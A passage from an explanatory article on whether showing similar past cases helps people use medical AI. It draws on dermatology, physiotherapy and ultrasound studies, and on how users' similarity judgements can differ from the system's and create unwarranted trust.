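Every explanation that increased the gain when the AI was right also increased the loss when it was wrong. Similar images improved accuracy overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If neither effect changed in size, an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would make people who saw similar images less accurate than they were on their own. Similar images also improved accuracy by only 1.5 points more than the prediction alone, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily.

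In the other part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a picture. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and its help added 21.5 percentage points. The AI's mistakes did not mislead the physicians the way they misled the lay participants. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone, so similar images gave them no advantage. In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming an opinion did worse when the suggestion was wrong.

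These mixed results fit the wider research on explanations in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies that tested whether explanations of any kind affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### Whose similarity is it?

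There is some evidence that examples can help people notice errors. Gallée and colleagues cite a study in which Chen and colleagues compared examples with explanations based on features, using tables and texts, and found that examples gave "strong and accurate signals of prediction unreliability". This is plausible because if the most similar past case looks nothing like the new one, or had a different outcome, the user has a reason to doubt the prediction.

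Whether the user gets this warning depends on how developers choose the examples. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the similar images always had the label the AI predicted, so when the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, people saw real melanomas that looked like the mole. If the display had included the most similar images regardless of label, some might have been harmless moles. SupportPrim PT has a related limitation because it displays the treatments of similar patients who did well. A physiotherapist might also want to know about similar patients who followed the same plan and did badly.

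Users also judge for themselves how similar the cases are, and they may do it differently from the system. One sonographer in the study by Nicolson and colleagues couldn't understand why some prototypes came from foetuses of completely different ages. The researchers had let a prototype count towards several age groups because they expected the same visual features to be useful across them. The sonographer probably took "this looks like that" to mean that the two foetuses were about the same age. Another participant wrote that the marked regions often had nothing to do with the test image.

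A mismatch that people notice is confusing but fairly safe. It is riskier when the retrieved case looks right to the user for reasons unrelated to the system's. Suppose a doctor sees that a past patient has the same symptoms and history as her current one, but the network matched the two because their scans came from the same machine. The past case may still help her, because her own comparison is sound and the record is real. But she would be wrong to conclude that the network compares patients sensibly and that she can trust its next recommendation.

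A similar case can therefore be better evidence about the patient than about the system. Participants were as satisfied with a case alone as with a case and a comparison. Gates and colleagues suggest that people are comfortable making their own similarity judgements, at least on an everyday subject. They find this encouraging for systems that use neural networks to measure similarity, since users may not mind that the measure is opaque. But if people are equally satisfied whether or not they know how the system compares cases, their satisfaction can't show that they understand how it does so.

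How much harm this does probably depends on the user's expertise. Xu, quoted by Zewe, says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people may use the same explanation to form their opinion. Physicians can usefully check the system's idea of similarity against their own, and asking them for a diagnosis before showing them any cases would help keep that check independent. Someone who knows little about skin disease can't make this check and will mainly see that the pictures look alike.

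Researchers could measure how much the system's similarity measure adds to people's trust in a prediction by sometimes replacing the retrieved case with a random one that has the same outcome, then comparing how much people trust the prediction. People probably wouldn't accept just any case, though. In a study by Papenmeier and colleagues that Gallée and colleagues describe, participants saw which words had led a program to classify a text as offensive, and nonsensical explanations could reduce their trust.
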